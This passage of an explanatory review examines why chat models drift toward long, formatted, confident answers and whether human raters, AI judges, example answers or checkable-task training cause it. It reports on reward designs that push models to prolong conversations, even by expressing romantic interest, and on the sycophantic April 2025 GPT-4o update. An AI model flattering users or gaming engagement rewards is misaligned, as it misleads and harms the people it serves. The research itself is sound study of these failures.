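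Getting the sign of the penalty for extra turns wrong would be worse than getting its size wrong. Suppose a developer counts extra turns as engagement and adds 0.1 points for each, but still subtracts 0.1 per 100 words. The clarifying question now scores 1.03, more than the short answer at 0.96. A second, needless ten-word question adds another 0.09, so the model scores highest by asking questions for as long as the user will tolerate them.

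Longer conversations aren't necessarily more useful to the people in them. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports a test of an online shopping assistant with real customers. The researchers had defined success as longer conversations, and customers had longer conversations with a version that gathered more information before recommending products. Purchases also rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

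Other evidence suggests that rewarding length could do harm. In simulated dialogues, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that rewarding only the length of users' messages increased signs of distress and led users to dwell on their problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation, and people who were already attached to a chatbot may have talked more anyway. But a model trained to prolong conversations could still learn to express romantic interest.

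CollabLLM's interactivity score has some of this risk, since a judge may reward a question merely for being engaging. The task score and the token penalty reduce it. Zeng and colleagues go further by penalizing each turn, so a question raises the total score only if it improves the result enough to offset the penalty.

Different reasonable definitions of a good conversation can lead to different behaviour. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, mainly to give directions. Over more than 1,400 encounters, it learned whether to speak slowly or quickly and whether to reply briefly or in detail. Depending on the condition, the researchers rewarded it for a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, or an exchange of at least two turns. Each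 reward led the robot to favour a different mix of speed and detail.

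## Style drift: how much of it comes from raters

Chat models' long, formatted, confident answers are an example of style drift, a change in style that training produces without anyone asking for it. Raters' comparisons are one possible cause. But the models also learn from web pages, example answers, AI judges and problems whose answers a program can check, and their style alone doesn't show which of these was responsible.

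### What would show that raters caused it

Researchers could isolate the raters' effect on style in three ways. They could measure one model's style before and after training on human preferences. They could have people and AI judges label the same answers, then train a model on each set of labels. Or they could keep the same raters and answers but change the raters' instructions or pay.

Comparing a model before and after preference training rules out pre-training and example answers as causes of the change, because both versions share them. It doesn't show that human raters were necessary, since an AI judge's choices might have changed the model in the same way. Training one copy of the model on human labels and another on AI labels would test that. Changing the raters' instructions would show whether they like long answers themselves or choose them because they think the job requires it.

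Much of the before-and-after evidence relies on labels that did not come from human raters. Of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, only WebGPT contained direct human comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral on preference data from an AI judge.

### One model before and after human ratings

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), some of the people who supplied the ratings also judged the resulting models. In 2023, 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored the answers of various chat models. The researchers used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. One version was trained on everyone's ratings pooled together, and another also learned a short numerical profile of each person. In 2025, 530 of the same participants compared both versions with the original model and with a fourth model that had a description of the participant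 in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

The original model's first answers averaged 306 characters, and the tuned versions' averaged 355, or 16% longer. Participants preferred the original model's first answer in 22.0% of trials, the pooled version's in 28.5% and the personalised version's in 31.8%. The fourth model wrote the shortest answers, at 262 characters, and participants preferred them least often.

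The odds of winning were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. At that rate, the 49 characters that training added would raise the odds by about 25%. The pooled version's odds were 31% higher than the original's, so length could account for most of its advantage. The researchers' adjustment for length supports this, since it shrank the pooled version's lead much more than the personalised version's.

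Training on these ratings made answers longer even though the researchers had tried to keep length from affecting the ratings. In 2023 they instructed the models to answer in under 50 words, so participants never compared a short answer with a page-long one.

At least some of the extra text had substance. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the answers for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.46 points higher than the others for specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content. With length held fixed, specificity was the strongest predictor of participants' ratings. The tuned models also scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for presenting themselves as a friend or social peer.

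By contrast, the tuned models were slightly less opinionated (by 0.11 points), meaning less inclined to take a clear position instead of hedging. This trait had no measurable effect on the ratings. One of the four conversation topics was a controversial subject, where people might prefer a balanced answer. Taking a side in a dispute also isn't the same as sounding sure of a fact, so the result only partly tests whether ratings make models more confident.

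Meta had already put the starting model through preference training, so the experiment shows only what further human ratings add. It also lacks a version trained on an AI judge's labels for the same answers. Still, the raters preferred the resulting models two years later, although the share of them who used chat models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. More experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have changed what they say they want. When they reread their 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

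### People and AI judges on the same answers

If AI judges favor longer answers more than people do, some of the length attributed to human raters may come from the AI judges that developers use in their place. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with those of the people who labelled the HH-RLHF dataset. The models usually agreed with the human choice when it was the longer answer, but much less often when it was the shorter one.

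Saito and colleagues turned this into a measure that is zero when a judge matches people equally well in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The people in HH-RLHF also leaned towards longer answers, so the AI judges exaggerated a human tendency. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a rule of thumb from human data, but did not test this.

Those judges are now several generations old. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested more recent models that judge spoken answers. It used pairs from a spoken dataset based on Arena in which people had called a tie and one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model tested favoured the longer answer. However, ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour particular systems, so GPT-4o-Audio still ranked the systems accurately overall. A judge can therefore rank chat models well and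 still push training towards longer answers, because training pairs often contain two answers of similar quality from one model.

Some automatic labels show a weaker preference for long answers. In *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right for the labels. But optimisation can enlarge a small difference, so these figures don't show how long a chat model's answers would become.

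Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the role of each participant and rank the conversations that participant had ranked. GPT-4o roughly reproduced the overall order of the four models, but it matched individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. GPT-4o and human raters may therefore look interchangeable to a developer who only wants to know which model most people prefer.

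In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training on human labels and training on AI labels lengthened summaries by almost the same amount, so human preferences weren't necessary for the effect. The leading laboratories don't disclose how they mix the two kinds of labels, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's answer length comes from each.

### The same raters under different instructions

Of the cases here, OpenAI's work on book summaries comes closest to testing the effect of instructions. Raters were told to treat length as a budget, and length had no significant effect on their ratings, whereas people had rated longer news summaries higher. The instructions may explain the difference, but no second group rated the book summaries without them, so the texts, the raters or the range of lengths may also explain it.

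In a controlled version, researchers would randomly assign raters to different instructions and show them all the same pairs. They could give one group no guidance on length, give another the budget rule, and tell a third that the user will answer any clarifying question. They would then train a chat model on each group's choices. If the budget rule removed the growth in length, whoever wrote the original instructions would be largely responsible for that growth.

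Pay could also matter, because a fixed fee per comparison rewards speed, and raters can see which answer is longer well before they can work out which is correct. A bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to read closely, but it may not be enough. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had such a bonus, and training the model still made them more likely to accept wrong answers. All of them were offered the bonus, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it.

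### Other sources of chat style

Example answers can change a model's style before anyone compares two of its replies. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, describes an attempt to make a chat model reason at greater length by varying the share of long worked reasoning in its supervised fine-tuning data. A larger share improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks but also filled the answers with excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking. This is good causal evidence, because Mistral changed the examples deliberately and the style changed with them. But it concerns rambling, not the tidy headings and complete coverage of a typical chat answer.

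Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could also make answers longer. If a program checks only the final result, it doesn't directly penalize extra working, which may help the model reach the right answer. *Ministral 3* notes that Qwen 3's developers used a stage of this kind before general preference training and that Mistral's developers did not, and calls this a likely reason why the two models differ in verbosity. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with example answers.

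Some human data may also contain text or judgements from other chatbots. Schulman told Patel that people hired for a labelling task might paste it into their favourite chatbot and copy back the result. He called this "unintentional distillation" and thought it might partly explain why different companies' models resemble each other. He added that smaller developers can deliberately copy another model's outputs or use that model as a judge. Schulman gave no figures, but if raters often use chatbots this way, a dataset labelled "human" contains some of the same biases as one from an AI judge.

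Pre-training most clearly affects how often a model asks questions. Even before any chat training, Llama 7B asked far fewer follow-up questions than people did. Someone writing a web page can't ask the reader a question and wait for a reply, so the explanations in a model's pre-training text are mostly written to anticipate what the reader needs.

### Two cases of tuning towards users

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave users' reactions more weight in training by adding a reward based on their thumbs ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward and the update's other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

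Before the launch, some expert testers who had talked with the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its offline evaluations and a small trial with users. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that users' approval had helped to create. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

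The case is evidence about clicks from users, and it may count in favour of the other signals, since the primary reward had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how much of that reward came from paid raters. Sycophancy also rose in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, so paid ratings can produce it too. The fault OpenAI described was agreeableness, which can appear in a short answer as easily as in a long one, so a model's style can drift badly without its answers getting longer.

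In the same month, Meta entered a chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 on the leaderboard of Arena, then called LMArena. Arena's voters are users judging answers to their own prompts, so success there doesn't show what paid raters reward. The variant also differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released, so votes for it don't show that users approved of the released model's style.

Headings, lists and bold text help an answer win on Arena even at equal length, so a developer who tunes a model for Arena has reason to change the format of its answers as well as their length. To find out whether length, format or both helped the Llama 4 variant, researchers would need both versions' answers to the same prompts, and votes adjusted separately for length and format.

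### How long answers are now

Measuring drift by comparing a pre-trained model with its tuned version is difficult because the pre-trained model may keep generating text until it reaches the token limit, which makes the length of its "answer" hard to define.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems. He suggests that RLHF is a plausible origin of large models' wordiness, and says this is consistent with verbosity differing more among instruction-tuned models than among base models. He makes that comparison in a single clause in the discussion of limitations and gives no figures for it. In context, it concerns the gap between large and small models, so it doesn't mean that tuning makes a given model wordier. Llama 3 70B is the only base model in the study that appears alongside its own tuned version.

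Hakim's main experiment gives better evidence that some of the length is unnecessary. On 115 problems where small models had done better than large ones, asking for brief answers cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly. Brevity also did not help the large models catch up with small ones on reading comprehension.

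Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compared successive releases directly. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a short reply and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Some prompts were unclear or nearly empty, such as "help" or "42", and the ideal reply to most of these was a brief request for clarification. Others asked for a single fact or one line of code. The count excludes formatting marks and any reasoning that the provider reports separately. The table shows the median excess for some of the models, and the last column averages the three medians.

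| Model | Unclear message | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 133 | 181 | 286 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
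| Llama 3.3 70B | 164 | 126 | 649 | 313 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 139 | 232 | 658 | 343 |

Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly longer answers, but the correlation was only 0.21. If the models were independent, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 12% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the first generation of RLHF-trained chat models, had the least excess of all.

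Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the excess fell from 396 characters to 21 on one-line coding tasks but rose from 58 to 190 on unclear messages. A constant rater preference for length would not produce that pattern without some other change in training. It is consistent with developers having corrected wordiness where a short answer is obviously right, but not where the model has to work out what the user wants.

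However, the excess on unclear messages doesn't measure how often a model fails to ask for clarification. GPT-5.2, for example, replied to "42" with the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and then asked for context. A careful question that lists several possible meanings would also count as excess.

Borisov and colleagues also ran some models with reasoning switched on and off. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the average excess differed by 2 or 3 characters. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the excess was 426 characters without reasoning and 215 with it. So reasoning before an answer doesn't always make the visible reply longer, but the comparison doesn't show how reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks changed these models.

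The paper covers only models available by the end of 2025. Its prompts also have obvious short answers, so it can't show whether answers to open questions, such as how to sleep better, have become longer.

### How firmly each feature can be attributed to raters

The evidence that human raters cause style drift is strongest for length. Summaries and chat answers both got longer after training on human judgements, and in *PRISM-X* the increase came from people rating answers to their own prompts. But AI judges can produce the same increase, example answers can add to it, and recent models vary too much for one cause to explain. How much human ratings lengthen the answers of any current commercial model is therefore unknown.

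There is strong evidence that people like formatted answers, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused models to write them. Answers with headings and lists win more votes than plain answers of the same length. In Lambert's small comparison, headings and lists appeared at the preference stage of training, but the comparison didn't separate human labels from AI ones. Developers may also have wanted structured answers, in which case the format is partly a design choice rather than drift.

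A confident tone is harder to attribute to raters. They plausibly contribute to it, since they miss errors in assertive answers and hedged texts lose slightly more often than they win. But rewarding correct answers can produce overconfidence without any raters, and reward models penalise hedges far more heavily than the human choices in their training data would suggest. In *PRISM-X*, models tuned on ratings from people took clear positions slightly less often.

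Of these habits, asking too few questions is the one raters contribute to least. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured direct advice over clarifying questions, and preference training reduced follow-up questions in the models that Shaikh and colleagues tested. But most of the gap between how often Llama 7B and people ask questions arose in pre-training, and example answers seldom contain questions either. Raters who see one message at a time probably make the habit worse, but a model trained without them would still have to learn to ask questions.
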